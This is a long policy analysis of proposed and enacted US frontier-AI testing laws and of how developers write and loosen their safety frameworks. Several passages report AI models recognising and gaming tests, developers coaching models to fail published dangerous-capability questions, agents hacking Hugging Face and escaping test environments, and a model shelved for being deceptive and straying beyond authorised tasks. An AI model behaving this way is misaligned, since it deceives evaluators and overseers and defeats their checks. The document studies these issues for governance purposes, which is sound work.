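Yet no test result would make a release illegal. The ban depends only on whether the developer takes part and hands over what the department asks for. Larkfield could submit its model, learn that it was far better at helping with biological weapons than the in-house test had suggested, and still sell it. It's unclear whether Larkfield would have to wait for the results. The bill requires the department to give it a formal report but sets no deadline, and doesn't state whether a developer has "participated" once it has handed over the model or only when testing ends.

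This is partly deliberate, because Hawley and Blumenthal designed the programme to produce evidence for later laws. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing. The department would also have to develop options, "including potential nationalization", in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. California's working group also wanted more evidence before stricter rules, but it relied mainly on companies to disclose what they knew, whereas S. 2938 would let the government gather evidence itself.

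Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred an approach closer to California's. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that he urged Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks before release. His remarks were not about S. 2938 in particular.

The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, and the bill had not become law by December 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

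### Approval before release

According to CSIS, OpenAI publicly advocated licences for powerful frontier models around the time of the first global summit on AI safety. The idea fell out of favour in Washington but returned in 2026. In July, news that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face prompted lawmakers to call for compulsory testing before deployment, according to the article on Lieu's website. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

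Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. In his news release, carried by Targeted News Service, he presents it as a way to put guardrails on the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department whose approval developers would need before releasing an advanced model. Neither account mentions a named test or a pass mark.

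Requiring approval is the most direct way to address the problem of companies choosing easy tests. It shifts the burden that S. 2938 leaves with the government onto the company. Before releasing its model, Larkfield would have to persuade an official that a score of 48%, against a threshold it had set itself, was good enough. If the official wanted a trial with beginners, Larkfield would have a strong commercial reason to run one.

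The weakness is that Congress or the regulator has to decide what result deserves approval. If Congress leaves this to the regulator, a developer might spend months preparing evidence without knowing the standard. Governor Hochul made a similar complaint about the first RAISE Act's ban on unreasonable risk. Issuing rules in advance would help, but it could also make approval routine. Developers would then learn to pass the regulator's tests, and the public might trust an approved model more than the evidence justified.

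Schiff introduced the bill a month before the end of the Congress, so he will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. In September, he had supported a different approach in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He called the idea of putting truly independent monitors inside AI companies promising and wanted a law requiring every company to have them.

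### Evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act would bring in the government's own evaluators. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline on 19 November 2026, and by early December the proposal was a discussion draft. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) mentions safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, but it names no test. Jacobs argued that companies "write their own rules" while their models break out of test environments.

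A resident evaluator at Larkfield might hear that the biology team had considered a harder exam and dropped it, or that an earlier version of the model had scored 53%. The evaluator could ask to repeat the test before the company had announced a release date. Since the government would send its evaluators by law, Larkfield could not end the arrangement if it disliked their findings, whereas Anthropic or OpenAI could end theirs with the outside groups they have let in.

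Industry groups are likely to resist. NetChoice, a trade association, told the Washington Examiner that even the audits and data-sharing in the June House draft could put trade secrets at risk, and an official who sits in on research meetings would learn far more than an auditor. Evaluators might also come to share their hosts' views or hope to work for them. Rules on confidentiality and later employment would reduce both problems, but strict rules would make it harder to recruit people whom AI companies can pay much more.

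Another difficulty is that most of the draft's measures would not start until 18 months after passage, according to Hashim and colleagues. Even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, by which time developers will probably have replaced today's models several times.

The September letter organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the general case for such powers. Its signatories wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers have any meaningful insight into whether companies are following their own safety commitments, and that voluntary access extends only as far as the companies allow. The embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI weaken the first claim slightly, but both companies limit what outsiders can publish, which supports the second.

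### When the testers fall behind

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation wasn't finished by a deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind companies only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

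Suppose the agency has four teams and each needs six weeks per model. Together they can examine about 34 models a year. If developers submit 50, nearly a third will reach the market with no government test or only part of one. Developers could make this worse by submitting several models at once.

Without a deadline, the delay falls on developers instead. Sixteen of the 50 models would have to wait, including some that were harmless or that fixed security problems in earlier versions. Small companies would suffer most, because they have fewer other products to sell in the meantime. Choosing between these two rules means choosing who should bear the consequences of an understaffed agency. For models that might help someone kill thousands of people, waiting seems the better default. A sensible law would limit the wait to models that score well on a quick screening test, much as the EU's Code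 of Practice uses simple benchmarks to decide which models can skip an outside evaluation.

More money would shorten the queue, but the work also needs virologists, security researchers and engineers who can get the best performance out of an unfamiliar model. If several American agencies, state centres and licensed private verifiers started testing at once, they would compete with each other and with the EU's AI Office for the same staff.

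Classified tests are harder for developers to train their models on and less useful to attackers, but they also prevent outside scientists from finding mistakes. If the Energy Department reported that Larkfield's model was safe, nobody without clearance could check whether the testers had mistaken the model's refusals to answer for a lack of knowledge. S. 2938 would give the detailed report to the developer and send Congress a summary and analysis of outcomes, but it doesn't require a public report. The department could publish the type of test, the number of attempts and the margin of error without revealing the questions, which would be more than SB 53 requires of Larkfield.

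## Why do most drafters leave the choice of test to developers?

Drafters have mostly argued that AI testing is too new, and changes too quickly, for a legislature to name a test. Researchers add that developers know best how to bring out their own models' capabilities. Bills that follow companies' existing practices have also been easier to pass. These are fairly good reasons to keep benchmarks out of statutes, but most are much weaker reasons to stop a regulator from choosing a test and replacing it when a better one appears.

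### What drafters and supporters said

When Senator Wiener defended SB 1047 in 2024, he said that it was not yet possible to write complete safety guidelines and that the bill had to leave room for the field to change. California's working group also called evaluation methods immature. According to CSIS, European legislators wrote broad duties and left the details to the Code of Practice because generative AI was so new. CSIS also notes that EU member governments were reluctant from the start to put duties on frontier developers, so the technology's novelty was probably not the only reason.

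Supporters of the FRONTIER Act argued along similar lines in July 2026. In *What They're Saying*, a set of statements from Lori Trahan's office, Andrew Freedman of Fathom says that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says that independent verifiers make the bill adaptive in a way "static rules never could". Both men objected to fixed rules, but they were defending a bill under which licensed outsiders, not the developers themselves, would judge the largest developers, using the outsiders' own methods.

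Two other arguments against naming a test are that a developer could train its model to do well on a published test, and that a published test on biological weapons or cyberattacks might help an attacker. SB 53 lets developers redact dangerous details from their reports, so its drafters saw a risk in publishing such material. That risk explains why some results may stay private, but it doesn't explain why the law names no test.

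### How good are today's tests?

The claim that testing is immature has strong support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review guided by more than 100 experts, concludes that reliable testing before release became harder during 2025. It found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

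Suppose a model gives harmful help in 5% of real conversations on some topic but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises four out of five test conversations, testers will see harmful help in only 1% of all test conversations. Running more of them would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the real rate of 5%.

A test can also accurately measure the wrong thing. The laboratory trial with beginners suggested that exams may overestimate how much a model helps someone do lab work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates a model's ability to do something harmful from its tendency to do it. Success on a task is weak evidence of when the model would attempt it outside the test, or how reliably it would succeed. Benchmarks may also leave out the tools, permissions and users that determine what a model does after release. A model that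 can only write text during a test may be able to send emails and spend money once a customer connects it to other software.

Red-teaming avoids some of these problems because testers can adapt to the model in front of them, but other teams may not get the same results. Bengio and colleagues report that the outcome can depend on the team's members, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use. They also warn that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low. If a trick works once in 1,000 independent attempts, a team that makes 500 attempts has a 61% chance of missing it, while a million attempts by the public would succeed about 1,000 times.

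These findings suggest that a fixed pass mark would be premature. A law that allowed the release of models scoring below 40% on a named exam would set a legal threshold that nobody can yet translate into a probability of harm.

Immature tests can still be useful, though. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners develop biological weapons. A law could require the same caution when test results are inconclusive.

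The immaturity of testing is also an odd reason to rely on the developer's choice. If researchers can't say which biology test is best, Larkfield can't know either, and outsiders have little basis for objecting when it picks an easy one. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable. A common test would at least produce comparable results.

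The report describes an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. A law could require every developer to run a common test and report the score, with no consequences attached. That would be less likely to entrench a mistake than a pass mark, and it would help produce the missing data.

### Old tests and coached models

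Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A test made of ten-minute tasks would therefore soon have stopped showing which of the strong models were better.

An outdated test of this kind for dangerous abilities tends to err on the side of caution, because once every new model gets nearly full marks, all of them exceed the legal limit, including some that add little to the danger. It is more worrying when a new danger appears that the test doesn't cover, as happened with "poke and sniff" meat inspection.

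The worry that tests will become outdated doesn't alone explain why American drafters left them out. The drafters put a compute threshold in SB 53 that also ages, and only the legislature can change it. They seem to have accepted this because they wanted the law to have a clear scope.

Developers want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, whereas the usual worry with ordinary benchmarks is that a model has memorised the questions and scores too high. A developer training for the test could teach its model to refuse or fail the published questions and leave related knowledge in place. Larkfield's model might then score 20% on the official exam and still explain the same procedures to a user who phrased the questions differently.

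This is a good reason not to print a fixed list of questions in a statute, but it hardly supports letting Larkfield write its own test, since the company would know that test even better. An outside tester who draws fresh questions from a secret bank would make this kind of coaching much harder.

Keeping the questions secret would also avoid most of the danger of publishing biological or cyber tests. A law can require a named exam without printing the questions, much as laws require doctors to pass licensing exams that candidates don't see in advance. S. 2938 would go further, with classified tests. The need for secrecy has little bearing on whether a company or an official should write the questions.

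### What developers know about their models

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies have an advantage in elicitation, or drawing out everything a model can do. The best approach can differ a lot between models, and a company's staff know which techniques work on theirs. A government that prescribed one method for everyone might therefore underestimate what some models can do.

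Suppose Larkfield's model scores 48% under the prescribed method, but the company's engineers could raise that to 57% by adding a search tool they know the model uses well. The official result would be comparable with other companies' results, but it would understate what the model can do by nine percentage points.

But knowing how to reach 57% doesn't give Larkfield a reason to try. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that commercial incentives, evaluator bias and occasional testing create blind spots that a company's own programme can't overcome. It cites the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that in 2025 attackers inserted malicious prompts into AI tools already in use at more than 90 organisations.

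The paper concludes that self-evaluation is structurally incapable of ensuring safety. If that means company testing is useless, it goes too far, since several developers added safeguards in 2025 when their tests left doubt. The CrowdStrike example is also a weaker argument against developer testing than it seems, because an independent evaluator who tested a model only before release would have missed the same attacks.

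Schuett and colleagues also distrust the companies' incentives, assuming that market pressure leads developers to spend too little on safety. They find it unclear whether this supports general principles or detailed rules, because companies might abuse the freedom that principles give them but might also game detailed rules.

Developers' knowledge is a stronger reason to let them handle elicitation than to let them choose the exam or the threshold. A regulator could choose the exam and require Larkfield to get the highest score it can from its model, while an outside tester checks that Larkfield's engineers made a real effort.

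### Copying company practice

CSIS found that the bills closest to company practice were the ones that passed, and its history of particular clauses fits that finding. One of the most controversial parts of SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York contains this "kill switch". Versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but the requirement disappeared from both amid industry opposition.

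CSIS attributes some of the similarity between the laws to the small number of people and companies that helped shape them. Only a few companies can afford to build frontier models, so largely the same ones, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, lobbied or advised legislators each time. Some of the same academics were also involved. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped write the California working group's report and was a vice chair of the group that drafted the EU Code's transparency chapter.

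The evidence comes from a few bills that differed in many ways, so it can't show how much the testing clauses mattered. SB 1047 let developers choose their tests in every version, and Newsom still vetoed it. Illinois then passed an audit requirement less than a year after California dropped one, so what is politically possible can change quickly.

A law based on industry practice may pass easily even if the practice is poor. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological terrorism. Legislators who want to copy industry practice therefore have to decide which companies to follow.

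### Could a regulator choose the tests?

A statute could require testing and let a regulator or standards body name and revise the tests. Most reasons for leaving the choice to developers are weaker when this is the alternative.

| Reason | Against a test in the statute | Against a test that a regulator can revise |
|---|---|---|
| Testing is immature | Strong against a pass mark, weaker against a duty to report scores | Similar, but mistakes are easier to correct |
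| Tests age | Strong | Weak if the regulator acts quickly |
| Developers can train for the test | Strong if the questions are public | Weak if the regulator keeps fresh questions secret |
| Dangerous questions should stay private | Only against printing the questions | Very weak |
| Developers know their models best | Fairly strong for elicitation | Equally strong for elicitation |
| Laws based on company practice pass more easily | Fairly strong | Still applies, because companies may oppose a powerful regulator |

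Schuett and colleagues nevertheless rejected this alternative for the time being. They wanted evaluation duties to stay general in regulations and voluntary standards as well as in statutes, because the companies had most of the expertise and information. They also warned that standards can be slow to change when many participants must agree, and that industry may dominate standards committees.

Europe's experience supports the point about speed. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi et al., 2026) reports that the Commission had not yet approved the sector-specific standards needed to put the AI Act into practice. It also cites surveys and studies in which uncertainty about the Act made companies hesitate to invest.

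But rule-writers can move faster than this. Independent experts drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice in nine months. China revised its chatbot tests within two years, although those tests look for prohibited answers, which are easier to judge than dangerous abilities.

Governments' lack of expertise is also a weaker objection than it was in 2024. CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release, and it has since added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CSIS. Its staff can now compare models from five companies. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues propose adding to regulators' knowledge through shared technical environments, where companies and regulators would run consistent, repeatable tests. Regulators could then use the results to revise standards and, eventually, the law.

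Under a revisable rule, the regulator might name a biology exam each year and keep the questions secret. Larkfield's engineers would get the best performance they can out of the model while an outside tester watches. The company would report the score along with the results of any tests of its own, and a high score would lead to a trial with beginners instead of an automatic ban. This arrangement would use the company's knowledge without letting it pick an easy exam. The regulator would still need enough skilled people to write the questions and judge the results.

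### When principles should give way to rules

Schuett and colleagues treat the choice between principles and rules as a scale. At the general end, a law would tell companies to use adequate methods to test their systems. A somewhat more specific law would mention evaluations and red-teaming, describe the kinds of ability to test, and require companies to use independent testers and consider the results in release decisions. At the specific end, a law would prescribe a detailed testing regime. They placed evaluation duties towards the general end because the field was "more art than science".

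Experts agreed much more on the need for testing than on how to do it. In an earlier survey that the paper cites, 98% of 51 specialists in AI safety and governance agreed that companies building advanced AI should test for dangerous abilities, and the same share agreed that these companies should hire outside red teams. But Schuett and colleagues found no established best practice for such tests.

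Their advice depends on regulators and third parties closely watching how developers apply the principles, and on governments urgently building expertise. Regulators would need access to company information and the power to correct bad practices, and some might work permanently in the developers' offices. The paper argues that a regulator can do this before it is ready to write detailed rules, because it is much easier to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to specify what they should be.

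SB 53 lets developers choose their tests but leaves out most of the oversight that Schuett and colleagues recommend. The EU's powers to check companies' tests are much closer to that recommendation. Supporters of California's approach can therefore cite the paper to defend not naming a test, but it doesn't support the lack of a regulator who can reject weak tests.

Schuett and colleagues expect regulation to become more rule-based as best practices emerge and regulators learn more. They would prefer rules if adequate safety measures existed and policymakers could write them down, if outsiders could improve safety methods about as well as developers can, and if legal certainty were a key aim. They don't name a measurable sign that testing has matured, so a company could keep arguing that it is too early for rules. They also mention that American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction,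 from concrete rules towards principles.

### Where management-based regulation fails

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) defends management-based regulation of AI, in which companies plan how to control their own risks. Coglianese and Crum compare fixed rules to guardrails, which only work if the regulator knows in advance where the road goes. AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for that. Even a sensible-looking rule can miss its purpose. If a law banned race as an input, for example, a model could still discriminate by using postcodes that correlate with race. They prefer a "leash", meaning flexible duties under continuing human supervision.

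According to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), almost all Western AI regulation up to then, compulsory or voluntary, took this management-based approach.

The argument from variety is less persuasive for frontier laws than for AI in general. Coglianese and Crum's examples include self-driving cars, social media and software that sorts photographs. Frontier laws cover a few companies with similar products and a short list of harms, and testers can give the same virology exam to every model. However, the best way to elicit abilities varies from model to model, and so does the speed at which those abilities change.

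Coglianese and Crum accept some fixed requirements alongside the leash. They think it reasonable to give an AI braking system the same performance test as any other brakes. A regulator might also require a chatbot to respond to a request for self-harm instructions with information about a crisis line. A compulsory virology exam could similarly be added to a company's own plan, although measuring whether a model could help someone grow a virus is much harder than measuring whether a car stops in time.

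Coglianese and Crum warn that companies may just "go through the motions" of producing plans if nobody supervises them. They think some kind of auditing by regulators or third parties is necessary, and want the law to define what information auditors can see. Where the potential harm is greater or a system has a bad record, they suggest closer monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results or even official approval of the company's plan. California and New York require no audits, even though Coglianese and Crum, two of the leading defenders of this approach, consider them essential.

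A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how an outside reviewer might identify a useful test without legislators having to think of it. A self-driving car detected a woman crossing a dark street 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but its software didn't consistently classify her as a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulator or auditor who reviewed the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night.

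Management-based regulation has worked in other fields, although Coglianese and Crum stress that good results are never guaranteed. They cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in states with pollution-planning laws and fewer foodborne illnesses after the government required food-safety plans. Pollution and food poisoning are common enough for researchers to measure a rule's effect on them. AI catastrophes would be rare, so a weak testing plan could look good for years because no incident had occurred. Regulators would have to judge the plan by the quality of its tests, which requires much of the expertise they would need to choose the tests themselves.

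## Do self-written testing duties bind the developers who write them?

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Since then, large developers have published safety frameworks and release reports, and critics have twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety promises. News coverage up to early December 2026 reports no fine or lawsuit under the law. Several developers loosened their promises during the year, and some of the best-known promises may not be in the documents that California can enforce.

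### What OpenAI promises on biological weapons

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53. The framework sorts biological and chemical risk into three tiers. A tier 1 model offers little advantage over a search engine or gives experts minor help. A tier 2 model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A tier 3 model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment.

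The framework defines the comparison for tier 2 fairly precisely. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the model has to help novices more than the tools available in 2021 did. Fixing the year is sensible, because a new model might look harmless compared with last year's model. But the framework sets no numerical threshold for a "meaningful" gain. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a laboratory task with 2021 tools and 14% can with the model. OpenAI could call that gain meaningful or negligible without contradicting its framework.

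The framework names no biology test. It promises "a suite of scalable evaluations" before deployment and mentions preset performance levels that suggest a model may have reached a new tier, but it publishes neither the tests nor the levels. The tier decision is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for help, so it could ask none and still follow this part of the framework.

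California's attorney general could probably prove a breach if OpenAI released a model without any biological evaluation, but he would have a much weaker case if OpenAI chose an easy one.

OpenAI has been more cautious than its wording requires. *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the system card for a coding model released in February 2026, reports that OpenAI treats the model as "High" in biology, as it does other recent models, and applies the matching safeguards. High is the lower of the two danger levels in the Preparedness Framework, the company's older and better-known safety policy. Applying the safeguards to every strong model protects the public better than exempting models that pass an easy test. But the label then reveals little about a new model, because it covers any improvement, slight or large, that falls short of the next level.

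### Grades for five developers

Readers can't directly compare the companies' biology results, because each company chooses its own test, threshold and amount of detail. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) offers a rougher comparison, in which reviewers graded nine companies across all kinds of AI risk, using evidence collected up to 3 June.

| Developer | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing | Overall |
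|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | B- | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |

Four of the five companies scored higher on sharing information than on assessing risk, and the fifth scored the same on both. This is roughly the pattern one would expect from a law that regulates disclosure and leaves the quality of testing to the company. It doesn't prove that SB 53 caused the pattern, because the leading companies published system cards and safety policies before the law existed. The institute also campaigns for stricter regulation, and the grades depend on its reviewers' judgement.

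The index credits these five companies with publishing fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but finds that the frameworks have "weak teeth". The institute reports that some lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decision.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first public accusation under SB 53, made within six weeks of the law taking effect by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. According to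 the Midas Project, OpenAI released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the clause and that the extra safeguards apply only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model. It also said it had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on its tests and the assessment of internal experts.

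OpenAI has no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxies, which are tests of related abilities. The Midas Project objected that proxies couldn't settle whether the model had this ability, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In the same release, OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level for cybersecurity but treated it as High anyway. It also lacked definitive evidence on autonomy, but there it concluded that the model fell short and left out the safeguards.

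OpenAI clarified the clause in a release report. SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes to their frameworks, but it has no procedure for interpreting a framework in such a report. OpenAI needed no justification if its reading was what the text had always meant, but it should have revised the framework if the reading changed the rule. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said he had read the documents and found no ambiguity.

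A court would have to decide whose reading was right. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but are more reluctant to penalize someone for breaking an unclear rule. OpenAI could also point out that it disclosed its interpretation when it released the model, which would make it harder to accuse the company of misleading anyone.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability programme that month. In January his office had sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexualised images produced by its chatbot. The xAI case had obvious victims, whereas a missing safeguard on a coding model that had not hurt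 anyone is much harder to turn into an urgent case.

### The pledge to halt development

OpenAI faced a more serious version of the accusation in July, after it disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face during a test. The Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level above High. If a model reaches it, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

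Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, quotes several experts who thought the models had reached that level. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown security flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading covered the hack but saw room for dispute about that phrase, because OpenAI might argue that its models hadn't exploited the most severe kind of flaw. A model can also reach the level by devising and carrying out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Severity is irrelevant to that second route, though OpenAI could still dispute whether the target was well defended or the attack was new.

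OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, another model it was developing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company paused some frontier training for two weeks after the hack, continued smaller projects under stricter controls, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It restarted the large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI also began requiring a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more computing power.

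Whether OpenAI kept its pledge depends on how one reads it. The pause was real and probably expensive, but it covered only some training, and in the framework OpenAI promises to halt development. OpenAI could reply that the pledge applies to a model that has reached Critical, and that Astra only might have. That reply is hard to reconcile with the Frontier Governance Framework, in which OpenAI describes treating models as past a threshold when it can't rule that out. But the pledge lasts only until OpenAI has specified good enough standards, so a short halt might satisfy it.

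An outside investigation did not resolve whether OpenAI had followed its framework. Mission Local reports that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the incident with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The groups also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded, which someone would need to know to judge whether it had complied.

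### Which framework does the law enforce?

In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding under California law. OpenAI then published the Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as its framework under SB 53. In July, Nolan called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment.

OpenAI's new governance framework overlaps a great deal with its older Preparedness Framework, and its highest cyber tier closely follows the older document's Critical level. The consequences differ, however. Under the governance framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it does not pledge to halt development. The governance framework also mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, and covers those it uses internally only in some cases. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

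That division is partly reasonable, because a company should be free to experiment with stricter rules without making each one a legal duty, and it might otherwise not write them at all. But the public hears about the stricter promises, while California's duty to follow a framework may apply only to the less strict document.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements could narrow this gap. The governance framework states that it and the Preparedness Framework "together describe OpenAI's practices". If OpenAI knowingly ignored part of the Preparedness Framework, the attorney general could argue that this statement was misleading. Proving that would be considerably harder than proving that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, because the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

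Anthropic keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that the framework had gone through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The current version lists the changes, but Anthropic has removed the three earlier versions from its website, so outsiders can't check the list against them.

### Looser or tighter?

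Zhu's study is the most systematic evidence on how frameworks change. It follows individual promises through twelve revisions by seven developers, including some revisions made before SB 53. Changes count as material if they alter, for example, who must act, what triggers the duty or how firm the wording is. Of 306 material changes to existing promises, 230 (75%) weakened a promise, removed it or moved it to another document.

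Six of the revisions came after SB 53 took effect:

| Developer and new version | Promises weakened, removed or moved | Promises strengthened | New promises | Material changes that the company's account did not clearly identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, version 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
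| Naver, version 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

In these six revisions, developers loosened 117 existing promises and tightened 45, so the existing text became weaker overall, although Google DeepMind and Meta tightened more promises than they loosened. The six revisions also added 121 new promises, which the 75% figure leaves out. These counts can't show whether the new promises make up for the loosened ones, because a new promise to hold an annual meeting counts the same as the removal of a pledge to stop training.

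The coding has weaknesses. Zhu counts a promise as weakened if it became stricter in one way and looser in another, though excluding these mixed cases only lowers the weakened share from 75% to 70%. Claude, a model made by Anthropic, did much of the first coding and all the independent checks, and Anthropic is one of the companies in the study. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no second person coded the documents independently. The finding about direction held up when different models did the coding, but their results agreed much less on whether a company had properly announced a change.

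The year's best-known change is in Anthropic's version 3.0. The company removed commitments to pause development on its own and separated what it promises to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic explained this change at length, but didn't mention in that explanation that it had also dropped a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Readers could therefore miss this smaller change.

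According to the Future of Life Institute's index, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or abandoned promises to pause as they approached dangerous limits, and some companies now make their promises depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

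A serious argument for such conditions is that if one developer stops and a less careful rival carries on, the careful company loses influence and the public may be no safer. But if every company promises to stop only when the others do, no company is obliged to stop first. A statute could solve that problem by imposing the same limit on every company, but SB 53 can't because it lets each company set its own.

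The law's duty to justify revisions hasn't made them noticeably easier to follow. For the three revisions before 2026 that companies published an account of, those accounts didn't clearly identify 60% of the material changes. For the five from 2026, the figure was 67%. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made things worse, but the figures fit Zhu's explanation that a company can justify changing its framework and still leave readers to find out what changed. Zhu proposes requiring a list of every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would serve much the same purpose, and Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, though not for version 3.0.

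xAI's June revision may be a clearer legal problem than anything the Midas Project alleged. Zhu found 44 material changes and no account of any kind. SB 53 requires a published justification within 30 days of a material modification. xAI could argue that the law's test applies to the framework as a whole and not to single promises, but with 24 promises loosened, removed or moved, that would be a difficult argument. Zhu doesn't accuse the company of breaking the law. If the revised document is xAI's framework under SB 53, though, the attorney general would hardly need to interpret it. He would mainly need to check whether a justification exists.

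### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it, as Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

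The delay is good evidence that a company will sometimes follow its own tests even when that means holding back a model, but much weaker evidence that SB 53 works. Jain referred to the company's standards, and neither California nor any other authority is reported to have ordered the delay. SB 53 has no release ban, so Bonta could not have blocked the model's release on the grounds that it was deceptive.

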